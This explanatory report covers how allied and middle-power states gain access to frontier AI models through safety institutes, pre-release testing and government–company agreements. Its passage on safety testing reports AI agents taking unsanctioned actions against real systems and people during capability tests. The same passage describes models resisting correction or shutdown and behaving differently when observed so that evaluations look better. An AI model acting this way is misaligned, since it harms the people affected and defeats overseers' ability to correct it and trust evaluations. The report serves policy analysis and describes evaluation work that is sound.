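# How allied and middle-power states obtain access to frontier AI models for national security

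## What access to a frontier model means, and why most states depend on others for it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build these models, most of them American and the rest Chinese. Since 2023, governments elsewhere, including those of the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan and Canada, have tried to secure access to them for national security. They want to defend their networks with the models, judge what an enemy could do with them, and check the developers' safety claims. None of the four can build a comparable model, so each depends on the permission of a foreign company and on a foreign government that can overrule that company.

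A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training until the model can write, program and reason. Anyone who has the weights and enough specialised chips can run the model. Everyone else sends requests over the internet to machines that someone else controls, and this dependence causes most of the difficulty with access.

### Frontier models and middle powers

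The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines general-purpose models as those that learn from large amounts of data and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models as general-purpose models at or near the state of the art. Legislators who need a more precise definition use the number of operations performed in training. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations, and the AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵. Courts can apply a fixed number, but it becomes a less accurate measure of capability as chips and methods improve. The relative definition matters more to a government seeking access, because a copy of the best model of 2024 is not a frontier model in 2026.

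"Middle power" is a more contested term, and scholars of international relations have never agreed on a definition. Schwab and colleagues report that the usual classifications rely on military and material capability, regional influence, conduct in multilateral bodies and a state's own description of itself. Writers on AI then narrowed the term to the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues instead classify states by their position in the AI economy, regardless of wealth. They define an AI middle power as a state that hosts no frontier developer but has some leverage over how others use the models, through its market, regional influence or rule-making. Their sample of twenty jurisdictions therefore includes Kenya, Nigeria and Peru as well as France and Japan. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the London research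 institute Chatham House, uses the term more loosely for countries that cannot compete with the two leaders but still aim to influence how AI develops.

The choice of definition affects how borderline countries are classified. France has Mistral AI and Canada has Cohere, which both train general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues still class both countries as middle powers because, by outside estimates, neither company had crossed the Californian threshold by 30 July 2026. Britain is hard to classify for a different reason, because Google DeepMind has its head office in London but belongs to Alphabet, an American company. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) distinguish the country where a firm has its headquarters from the country where the work takes place, and observe that neither connection by itself gives a government control. Because access depends on control,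 a middle power here means a state other than the United States and China that has influence and resources but does not control a frontier developer.

### Five things that "access" can mean

Officials and companies use the word "access" for quite different arrangements. Suppose a national cyber agency protects government networks and warns hospitals, banks and power companies about weaknesses in their software, and a foreign company trains a model that finds such weaknesses faster than the agency's staff can.

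The agency may only receive briefings about the model, either from the developer or from an allied government that has tried it and whose terms of access allow sharing. The agency can learn from them roughly how good the model is and perhaps which kinds of software are most exposed, which is enough to tell a hospital to install its updates this week instead of next month. But it cannot verify what it is told or use the model to test its own systems. The briefings can also stop at any time, though the agency keeps what it has already learned.

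Testing access is permission to evaluate a model's capabilities and safeguards, often before release. An agency's technicians can run the model on software whose flaws they already know, count how many it finds, and check whether the safeguards hold when a user asks for help with an attack. Only the developer can give them access to an unreleased model, and the developer's home government may forbid it. Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction in their sample outside the EU that legally requires model developers to carry out evaluations. They excluded defence and national-security instruments, many of which governments do not publish, so this finding may be incomplete. As far as the public record shows, though, government testers get access only when they are invited. An agency that is not invited to test the next model keeps its methods and old scores, but the scores become less useful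 with every release.

With defensive access, the agency may use a restricted model to find and repair weaknesses in its own country's systems, such as the tax office's code, rather than just study the model. The developer chooses which organisations get this access, with or without its government's approval, and has reason to choose carefully because attackers could use the same model to find weaknesses to exploit. Access can end as quickly as an account can be closed. Repairs already made would remain, but software changes constantly, so new flaws can appear. An agency cut off halfway through checking a power company's systems would also know that it had missed flaws it could no longer look for without the model.

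Ordinary use by government and defence looks much like use in any large office. The cyber agency's staff sort alerts and write code with the model, and a defence ministry summarises documents with it. The supplier is the developer, or a cloud company that resells the model, and the channel is usually a subscription or an API, a paid connection through which a customer's software sends requests to the supplier's machines. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, an essay on how middle powers should buy AI, considers these channels too flimsy for anything of strategic importance. Customers can rarely enforce the conditions of access, and suppliers still experiment with their prices and their range of models. He distinguishes three dangers by severity:

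- The supplier raises prices or quietly offers a weaker version.
- The supplier runs short of chips, or says it has, and gives priority to its own training runs or to customers at home.
- The supplier or its government cuts the customer off.

A state cannot stockpile a model's answers to future questions the way it can stockpile oil before an embargo. Leicht called cutting off access the "nuclear option" and thought it would ruin the exporter's credibility for a long time. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 a US export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend two of its models for all users.

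Possession comes closest to independence, and it covers two situations that officials sometimes confuse. In the first, the agency has the model's weights and can run it on its own machines, disconnected from the internet, on material too secret to send abroad. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but for a closed model the developer has to agree and its government has to let the weights leave the country. No one can remotely revoke a downloaded copy, but it becomes outdated as newer models appear. It may also be outdated from the start, since Leicht writes that open models are usually a generation behind the frontier.

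The other situation is local hosting, where the model runs in a data centre inside the country. This can keep sensitive data at home, but a foreign company that owns the machines or holds the keys to the weights can still switch the model off. The UK government's AI action plan, as Chatham House describes it, distinguishes between computing power that the state owns or allocates, that private firms own on British soil, and that foreign partners provide from abroad. Depending on who owns it and what the contract says, a private data centre near the cyber agency may be no safer from a foreign order than one in Texas.

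### Why governments want access

On security, Leicht expects hostile states and criminals to use models close to the best by stealing them, downloading open ones where these are near the frontier, or "jailbreaking" them (tricking them past their safeguards). A country that defends itself with weaker tools would then be at a disadvantage. He admits that nobody knows whether better models will favour attack or defence. He also has a stake in the conclusion, because he co-wrote a report on how Washington could promote AI exports to its allies.

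Even so, the argument is persuasive for the cyber agency, except that the agency needs a model at least as good as its attackers have, which may not be the best in existence. While a developer restricts a new model, most attackers don't have it. Organisations with defensive access can use that time to repair their systems before the capability spreads. A state without access faces the same attacks afterwards but hasn't had that time to prepare. Getting access a few months late could therefore leave a state more exposed than using a slightly inferior model all year.

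Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review treats advanced AI as essential to the next generation of defence, according to Chatham House.

Governments need briefings and testing for a different reason, to learn what capabilities are coming. Training determines a model's dangerous capabilities, and every product built on the model inherits them, so, as Schwab and colleagues point out, nobody can see them by examining a single application. A regulator who inspects one bank's chatbot learns little about whether the underlying model could help someone make a nerve agent. Without access to the model itself, a government has to rely on what the developer or another government tells it. Testing provides an independent check, but a limited one. Almost every evaluation body that Schwab and colleagues examined lacks the power to act on its findings, so it can warn ministers but cannot stop a release.

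Four kinds of capability matter most in safety testing, because a failure in any of them could do grave harm far from the country where the developer trained the model.

Cyber capability, the one in the running example, is the ability to find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. Biological and chemical capability concerns "uplift", which is how much a model helps someone make or use a weapon beyond what they could manage without it. Policy documents usually add radiological and nuclear weapons and call the group CBRN. Government testers can help developers in this area because some of the knowledge needed to judge the model's answers is secret.

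Autonomy is the ability to carry out long sequences of actions without a person approving each step. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each reported that AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, had taken unsanctioned actions against real systems and people during capability tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. The last kind, evasion of oversight, includes models resisting correction or shutdown, or getting around the people supervising them. Such evasion also undermines the other tests, because a model that behaves differently when observed can make evaluation results look better than they should.

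Leicht also makes an economic case for access. Firms with inferior AI may lose to rivals with better systems. High-frequency traders already spend heavily to save microseconds for a similar reason. AI-written filings and legal challenges may also overwhelm ministries. These are forecasts, and they are less convincing than the security argument because plenty of office work does not need the best model. But they do explain why governments rarely treat access as a matter for their intelligence services alone.

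### Why a state cannot simply build its own

The gap is clearest in funding. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives these figures for private investment in AI companies in 2025. The last column divides the American total by each country's.

| Country | Private AI investment, 2025 (US$ billion) | US total as a multiple |
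|---|---|---|
| United States | 285.9 | 1 |
| China | 12.4 | 23 |
| United Kingdom | 5.9 | 48 |
| France | 4.4 | 66 |
| Canada | 4.3 | 67 |
| Germany | 3.9 | 73 |
| Australia | 2.5 | 113 |
| South Korea | 1.8 | 161 |
| Japan | 1.1 | 258 |

The Chinese figure understates the country's effort because it leaves out state money. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. The table also leaves out what large technology companies spend on their own data centres, and most of that spending is American. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the companies' own guidance and projects that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft will make $720–740 billion in capital investments during 2026. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports the same guidance for two of the four, about $220 billion for Amazon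 and $170 billion for Microsoft. Not all of this money goes to AI.

On 30 July 2026, the European Commission opened a tender for AI "gigafactories", which are large computing sites. Brookings puts the public funding at up to €10 billion (roughly $11.7 billion), with at least €20 billion more hoped for from private investors. By comparison, the four American companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, or the equivalent of the EU's entire public contribution about every five days.

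AI computing power is concentrated where the investment is. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI's running summary of its research, 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving little for other countries. The American share is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's data, puts it at 78% for the first half of 2026 (何, 2026). Epoch AI found that, as of May 2025, Germany, Japan and France played only marginal roles in AI computing, although all three had long been leaders in conventional supercomputing.

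Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate in *The Compute Coalition* that the EU had less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI computing in 2025. All of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appeared to have less computing power than one site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic. They found no publicly known major AI site operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea. Counting computing power by location also somewhat overstates the allies' position, because five American companies owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, wherever it was located, according to Epoch AI.

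Even a government willing to spend heavily on its own frontier model would first have to wait for a data centre to be built. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the median time from approval to running chips in a large data centre is roughly 24 months in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, received its first chips in June 2025, the same month that the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in its AI gigafactories. By December, Abilene was running an estimated 100,000 chips, while the Commission was still preparing its call for proposals.

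The frontier keeps advancing while smaller countries build. Stanford HAI reports that world AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that pace held, capacity would multiply about thirtyfold during the 34 months it takes to open a British data centre. According to Leicht, even the most ambitious middle-power projects promise only to reach where America was a year ago. He also doubts that a new training method would let a smaller country avoid the expense, because searching for new methods takes computing power too and the leading companies have repeatedly found them first.

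Revenue also widens the gap, because sales of today's model help pay for training the next. Estimates in the Stanford report put annualised revenue around the start of 2026 at $25 billion for OpenAI and $19 billion for Anthropic. Mistral AI, Europe's best-known developer, had about $400 million.

Chinese developers produce models near the frontier even though China has only about a tenth of the computing power added since 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the biggest American one. South Korea, with far less money, produced eight of the notable AI models of 2025, compared with 59 for the United States and 35 for China, according to Korean science ministry figures cited by Brookings. A middle power can evidently train respectable models. But Brookings judges that the Korean models do not match the best American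 and Chinese systems, and a respectable model may not be enough for a cyber agency that has to find a flaw before an attacker does.

A national model would not fully remove the dependence either. Japan's Noetra project, a consortium with money from 44 companies and organisations, is developing Japanese models for robots and industry. Its planned computing cluster will use about 27,500 chips from Nvidia, an American company. Brookings notes that these chips leave the project exposed to American jurisdiction.

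## 2023 to March 2026: safety institutes and voluntary agreements with AI companies

A government that cannot train a frontier model can still ask to examine one, and Britain was the first to set up a public body to do so. At the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, eight major developers agreed to let its new AI Safety Institute check their models before launch, according to The Logic, a Canadian business news site. The governments present signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the country's AI minister, those risks included the misuse of models for disinformation, cyberattacks and the development of biological weapons.

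### A testing body without legal powers

When the chair of the UK institute arrived in Whitehall in June 2023, the science department employed one AI researcher, he wrote the following spring in a post for what is now the AI Security Institute. By then he had more than 30 technical researchers. The institute now reports over 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and advertises "priority access to top models" to potential recruits.

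The UK institute remains a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it cannot compel a developer to hand over a model. The UK and US governments set up their institutes partly to test models that developers submitted voluntarily, The Logic reports. In practice, the developer also decides which version of a model the testers see and how long they keep it. After the Bletchley summit, the UK institute had trouble getting access to the companies' models, according to The Logic, despite what the companies had agreed there.

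Cooperation between the UK AI Safety Institute and AI companies improved during 2024. Anthropic let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it that June, and the institute shared its results with its American counterpart.

A British law might not have worked better than a voluntary scheme, which could at least start at once. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer might then launch there later than elsewhere, and the weights would still be on machines abroad.

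The UK also worked through the US government, which has far more influence over American companies. In April 2024 the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of intent that usually has no legal force. Their AI safety institutes would develop tests together, share information and exchange staff, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. That August, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give the US institute, then part of the standards agency NIST, access to major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

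### The first joint tests

In autumn 2024 the two institutes tested unreleased models together for the first time. They first tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and then OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. They examined how much Claude could help with biological research, how well it could attack computer systems, how well it could write software and develop AI, and how easily a user could get around its safeguards. They tested o1 in the same areas except for safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests and helped the other improve its methods and interpret the findings.

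In their report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) say they had "a limited period of access" before release. Staff first ran a trial set of tasks and read the results by hand to look for faults in the tests that might have lowered the model's performance. They then corrected the prompts and test environments and ran the full set. The institutes warned that ordinary users, with more time, would probably get more out of the model and bypass its safeguards more thoroughly.

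For many of the tasks, the testers ran the model as an agent. Their software sent it a description of the task and a list of tools, such as a command line or a program for taking apart compiled code. The model proposed an action, the software carried it out in an isolated computing environment and sent back the output, and this repeated until the model solved the task or ran out of steps.

The US institute tested Claude on biology using part of LAB-Bench, a public set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Without tools, Claude did significantly worse than human experts in every category tested except reading data tables. It beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it had tools. The UK institute also tested Claude on biology but did not publish its findings.

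The cyber results for o1 are harder to interpret. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) counted a task as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. On Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from public hacking competitions, o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best older model in the US institute's comparison. Among the 47 exercises that the UK institute chose, o1 solved 79% of the "technical non-expert" tasks, compared with 90% for the best older model, and both solved 46% of the "cybersecurity apprentice" tasks.

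This result does not show that o1 was the less capable attacker, because OpenAI had supplied an early version that had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The testers wrote extra software to help it recover from errors, then found further faults after the first full run and had to repeat the whole set. The institutes cautioned that a version better adapted to tools might score higher. They also spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so an attacker with a larger budget might get further.

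The version of o1 they tested lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public release. Better agreements would not entirely remove this problem, because a model tested early enough for the developer to act on the findings may still differ from the one people will use.

Government testers contributed things that a company would struggle to produce alone. Of the 47 British exercises, 32 were private, which made it less likely that the answers were in a model's training data. Specialists from the US National Security Agency and the US cyber defence agency read transcripts of o1's attempts and gave their opinion on how realistic the tasks were. Both institutes gave the developers their initial findings before release. But they expressly declined to judge whether either model was safe or fit to release, so a minister who read the reports would have learned how the models compared with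 their predecessors on a few sets of tasks, but little about whether the models were a cause for concern.

### Institutes in Japan, Canada and Australia

Japan founded its institute in early 2024. The government designated it the country's central institution for AI safety in its 2024 Integrated Innovation Strategy, according to a presentation by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025).

Canada followed in November 2024 with an institute funded at C$50 million over five years. It differs a good deal from the British one. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada houses a small office for policy and international work, and most of the research happens elsewhere. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a research funder, pays for projects that academics propose, including one on fake evidence in the courts and one on models' bias against dialects. The National Research Council,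 a federal laboratory organisation, runs projects that the government chooses. It had 13 by the time of the briefing, on subjects including deepfakes, robot safety, the risks of autonomous agents and new benchmarks for models.

This research is useful, and some of it is relevant to national security. But little of it requires a developer to provide an unreleased model, and it does not give Canada a large standing team that could test one at short notice.

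In May 2024, before the Canadian institute existed, Britain and Canada agreed to exchange staff and share computing resources. According to the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, the UK institute would share its priority access to Britain's public AI computers for joint research. In July 2025 the two institutes added a C$1 million partnership to fund work on alignment, the problem of making a model pursue the goals its developers intend.

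Australia was much slower. It joined the other governments' network of institutes in 2024, but only in March 2026, when it signed an agreement with Canada, did the Australian Government announce that it planned to open its own institute in the first half of that year. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) described the institute in late May as "currently being established". Australia therefore did not yet have a fully working institute to make use of its agreement with Anthropic when it signed it on 1 April.

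### The international network

At a second AI summit, in Seoul in May 2024, eleven governments agreed that their safety institutes would share information and research. The Logic reported that sixteen companies, including Beijing-based Zhipu AI, also promised to assess their frontier models for harms, to set thresholds for intolerable harm, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks below those thresholds.

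The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in San Francisco that November. Its ten members were the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Canada and Kenya. They wanted to reach a common understanding of AI risks and contribute to safety standards that many countries would recognise.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes had already carried out a pilot test for the network. Between October and November 2024, they ran the same three benchmarks on Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta. The benchmarks covered general knowledge in fourteen languages, school mathematics and reading comprehension. Technical staff met weekly to coordinate. The members acknowledged that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but NIST explains that they wanted to learn how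 to test a model jointly rather than to find new results.

The pilot used Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that members could test without permission, so it gave no one access to a closed model. It could show whether three laboratories measured the same thing in the same way, which is useful to know before relying on another country's results.

Later exercises were similar. Singapore and Britain led tests of models in many languages, with Canada contributing Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. Such tests can reveal safeguards that work in English but fail in other languages. The network published joint test results and an inventory of risk-assessment tools at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. That July, Canada and Australia published the network's research agenda on synthetic content (AI-generated text, images and sound).

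By March 2026 the members had renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name omits the word "safety" and describes their joint exercises fairly accurately.

### From "safety" to "security", and the Technology Prosperity Deals

The two leading institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February as part of a new government plan for AI, according to ITPro's *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services*. The new name fitted work the institute was already doing, since cyberattacks and biology had been central to the joint tests of 2024. Later in 2025 the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name that suggested a move towards helping industry.

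The United States then wrote these priorities into agreements with its allies, called Technology Prosperity Deals. It signed one with Britain on 18 September 2025 and one with Japan on 28 October. Both deals cover AI, nuclear fusion and quantum computing. In each, the two governments intend to work together to promote exports of the "full stack", from chips and data centres to AI models.

Each deal also has a clause about the institutes. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, the American and British governments plan for their institutes to develop best practice in measurement and standards, improve their understanding of the most advanced models and exchange staff. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025) is blunter, describing the partnership between the institutes as one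 for "advancing and refocusing" towards a shared mission of promoting AI innovation. In the two documents' passages on AI, the word "safety" occurs only in the name of the Japanese institute.

Neither deal entitles an ally to test or use a model. Both are non-binding and commit no money. Either side can leave by written notice, and the deal ends 180 days later unless they agree on another date. The British deal also takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a wider trade agreement, the Economic Prosperity Deal. A trade dispute could therefore delay this part of the institutes' cooperation, but the governments specified that existing agreements, which include their April 2024 memorandum, would continue unaffected.

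The export clauses may matter more than the clauses on the institutes to an ally worried about losing access, because a government that wants to sell its models abroad has a reason not to frighten its customers. But this is only an incentive, and Washington remained free to put other interests first.

### What the developers agreed to

From February 2025, developers also signed memoranda with individual governments. Most of these cover growth, public services and data centres, with a paragraph or two on safety.

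The UK government signed three memoranda of understanding with AI companies within a year. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), Anthropic continues its research with the UK institute on the capabilities and security risks of AI. OpenAI committed to less. In the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agree to improve their understanding of capabilities and risks, which "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information. Google DeepMind made the strongest commitment, agreeing in the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) to give the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models".

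Japan's AI Safety Institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic on 29 October 2025, the day after the Technology Prosperity Deal. The institute's official summary, *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025), describes an exchange of information and good practice on how companies evaluate their models.

Canada's agreement is with Cohere, a domestic company that Schwab and colleagues placed below the frontier. It mainly concerns the use of AI in government (Government of Canada, *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence*, 2025). A spokesperson for the AI minister spoke of "discussions around potential future testing or evaluation" of Cohere's tools (Hemmadi, *Ottawa will look at Cohere's tools*, 2025). Cohere also expected to do research with the Canadian institute (BetaKit, *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian,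 UK governments*).

The table compares these five agreements with Australia's.

| Agreement | Access to models | Timing | Information sharing | Legal force | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK–Anthropic, February 2025 | No promise; joint research continues | None given | Data on how people use Anthropic's models | Voluntary, not binding | No clause |
| UK–OpenAI, July 2025 | No promise | None given | "May include" a new technical programme | Voluntary, not binding | No clause |
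| Canada–Cohere, August 2025 | Talks about possible future testing | None reported | Research with the Canadian institute, by Cohere's account | Not binding | None reported |
| Japan's institute–Anthropic, October 2025 | None in the official summary | None in the summary | Evaluation methods, good practice and technical trends | Not covered in the summary | Not covered in the summary |
| UK–Google DeepMind, December 2025 | "Priority technical access" to frontier models | No dates; no mention of release | "Enhanced" exchange on capabilities, economic effects and security risks | Voluntary, not binding | Lasts 36 months; no clause on leaving early |
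| Australia–Anthropic, April 2026 | No promise; "technical exchanges" | None given | Capabilities, risks and economic data | Statement of intent without legal effect | No clause |

Even the Google DeepMind agreement does not define "priority" or specify that access would come before release. Britain made the agreement with Google LLC of Mountain View, California. If Washington ordered Google to withhold a model, the company could not use a voluntary memorandum with the British government as a defence.

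The agreements have no exit clauses, but a formal right to leave would add little because a company that has made no binding promise can simply stop cooperating. The lack of a notice period matters more to the British and Australian testers, since notice would at least give them time to finish a test or make other arrangements.

These texts don't fully describe British access, and the working terms may be more generous than the public ones. Anthropic was giving the UK institute unreleased models in 2024, before the two had signed any of these documents, and the 2025 memorandum refers to an existing partnership without setting out its terms. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a separate research agreement under which the institute and the company share data and publish together.

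When Anthropic opened its Tokyo office in October 2025, it said it had "formal agreements" with the US centre and "ongoing work" with the UK institute. This difference fits the published record. In 2024 the US institute had a written promise of access before release, and in May 2026 Google and Microsoft agreed to give the US centre early access, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). British access seems to have depended more on habit and on the institute's usefulness to the developers. Such an arrangement can work well for years, but it gives the UK little basis for insisting on access if a company or its government changes policy.

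### Two accounts of the Australian agreement

Australia's memorandum is the clearest case in which the public text and the company's announcement do not quite match. In the Australian Government's (2026) published version, the parties intend to hold "technical exchanges" with safety and security institutions, including Australia's own, to build a shared understanding of capabilities and risks. They describe the document as a statement of intent that has no legal effect and commits neither side to future arrangements. In a summary of the memorandum, the government calls such arrangements "high-level" and offers similar ones to other companies.

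Anthropic described the same agreement more generously. It said it would share its findings on new models and take part in "joint safety and security evaluations" with the Australian institute. The company compared this with its arrangements in the United States, Britain and Japan, where it said "early access" had helped governments form an independent view.

The two accounts are compatible, because a technical exchange could include a joint evaluation, but they could lead to different kinds of access. Anthropic's staff might only brief Australian officials in Canberra on the company's own results, or Australian staff might run their own tests on an unreleased model. The text allows either, so Australia could not use it to demand testing access. The comparison with Japan does not settle the matter, since the official summary of the Japanese agreement covers evaluation methods and does not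 mention early access.

Anthropic's later agreements in Asia suggest that a government that signs one should not assume it will get priority access to unreleased models. South Korea signed in June 2026. Its institute and the company plan to run safety evaluations in Korean and share information on AI-enabled cyber threats, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic and South Korea partner on AI safety and cybersecurity*. Singapore signed on 14 October. *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026) reported that the company pledged technical exchanges to evaluate its models, much as it had in Australia. But Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the region, said that Singapore does not get priority access to unreleased models.

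Singapore had not secured early access, even though its sovereign wealth fund had led a US$30 billion investment round in Anthropic that February and the country ranks second in the world for use of the company's models relative to population. By October, however, the US government had begun to intervene in who could use Anthropic's models, so Sellitto's answer may not reflect what the company intended for Australia in April.

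### Access under political pressure

In Canada, a mass shooting prompted the government to seek an examination of OpenAI's model. On 10 February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. It then emerged that OpenAI had banned the shooter from ChatGPT the previous June over worrying conversations but had not told the police. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, met OpenAI's chief executive on 4 March and then announced that he would ask the Canadian institute to examine the company's model, according to paNOW's *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026).

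On 10 April, Solomon said that the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*). He had warned the company that it must protect children "or the hammer comes down", and the government was preparing a bill on online harms. Canada had no published agreement with OpenAI to rely on, but the threat of regulation seems to have worked. The access was narrower than access to test models. The protocols appear to be the company's procedures for spotting dangerous users and deciding when to call the police, and Canada could examine them only after the deaths had made the subject impossible to avoid.

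### Agreements between the institutes

Governments write more careful agreements with each other than with companies. The Australian Government's *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) is no more binding than the others, but it sets out who may see confidential material, gives the two countries 180 days to produce a work plan and requires six months' written notice to withdraw.

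Such agreements could let other countries benefit from one country's access. Australia and Britain agreed in May 2026 to share what they learn about new capabilities and risks, which would help an Australian institute that has few models of its own to test. How much Britain can share may depend on its promises to the developers, and it can share its findings more easily than the model itself.

Australia and Canada stated that their memorandum does not authorise the exchange of classified information, so the most sensitive findings, such as details of how a model helps someone build a weapon or break into a particular network, could need another channel. Britain and Canada renewed their own partnership in October 2026 and, according to the UK government's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), will send sensitive reporting through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that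 links them with the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

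## 2021 to early 2026: what intelligence and defence alliances share, and what they do not

The Five Eyes, which Britain and Canada chose as the channel for their most sensitive reporting on AI, grew out of a 1946 agreement between Britain and the United States to share intercepted communications. Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined over the next decade. The five countries' agencies now exchange intelligence, techniques and staff, and the country that collects a piece of intelligence normally decides who else may see it. In NZSIS's *BIM 2026* (2026), New Zealand's intelligence agencies describe the partnership as a source of "the capabilities, intelligence and skills" the country needs.

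"Capabilities" could in principle include an AI model, but an agency can share only what it owns or has a licence to pass on. The US National Security Agency (NSA) can give New Zealand a program that NSA engineers wrote, but a frontier model belongs to a company, and the NSA uses it on terms agreed with that company.

### Joint advice on AI

The alliance's published work on AI consists of advice and warnings. In April 2024 the NSA, two other American agencies and the cyber agencies of the other four countries issued *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (CISA, 2024), on how to run AI systems developed by others. The NSA (2024) intended it for defence companies and the owners of national security systems. The agencies therefore already expected some of their most sensitive users to depend on outside developers.

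Two years later the five countries addressed AI agents. NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), published on 1 May, covers both attacks on agents and the harm agents may cause through their own behaviour.

On 22 June 2026, the heads of six Five Eyes cyber agencies, two of them American, warned in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that they expect frontier models to transform both attack and defence within months. Most of their advice is familiar, as they admit: disconnect systems that need not be online, install security updates faster, replace unsupported software, restrict who can log in and rehearse for a breach. They also urge defenders to use AI, because their adversaries already do.

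The six signatories, four of whom led agencies outside the United States, did not explain how an ally should obtain the best AI for this purpose. Ten days earlier, the US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, and the order was still in force.

The agencies can share what a model finds without sharing the model. If the NSA runs a frontier model on the software of a common internet router and discovers a flaw, it can send Canada a description of the flaw and a way to detect attacks on it. But the NSA chooses what to examine and what to pass on, and an intelligence agency sometimes has reason to keep a flaw secret in order to exploit it. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) cites New York Times reporting that the NSA uses versions of Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of US military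 networks and to assess how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

The five countries do not issue every warning together, either. In September 2026, the NSA (2026) and two other American agencies published an advisory on the "distillation" (training one model on another's answers) of American frontier models by Chinese companies.

### Allied agencies apply to the companies

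When allied agencies want to use a model themselves, they go to its developer. According to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026), OpenAI began briefing Five Eyes members in April 2026 on GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, so that it could vet them and sign them up. They seem to have been invited early because they belong to the alliance. But OpenAI still decided who got access, and even US government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers.

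New Zealand's cyber agency, NCSC-NZ, described a similar relationship in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026). It said it was "accessing frontier AI models" and working with their providers, but did not name the models. Australia's cyber defenders obtained Mythos from Anthropic in an expansion that, Information Age reported, would also include India and Switzerland, which belong to neither the Five Eyes nor NATO.

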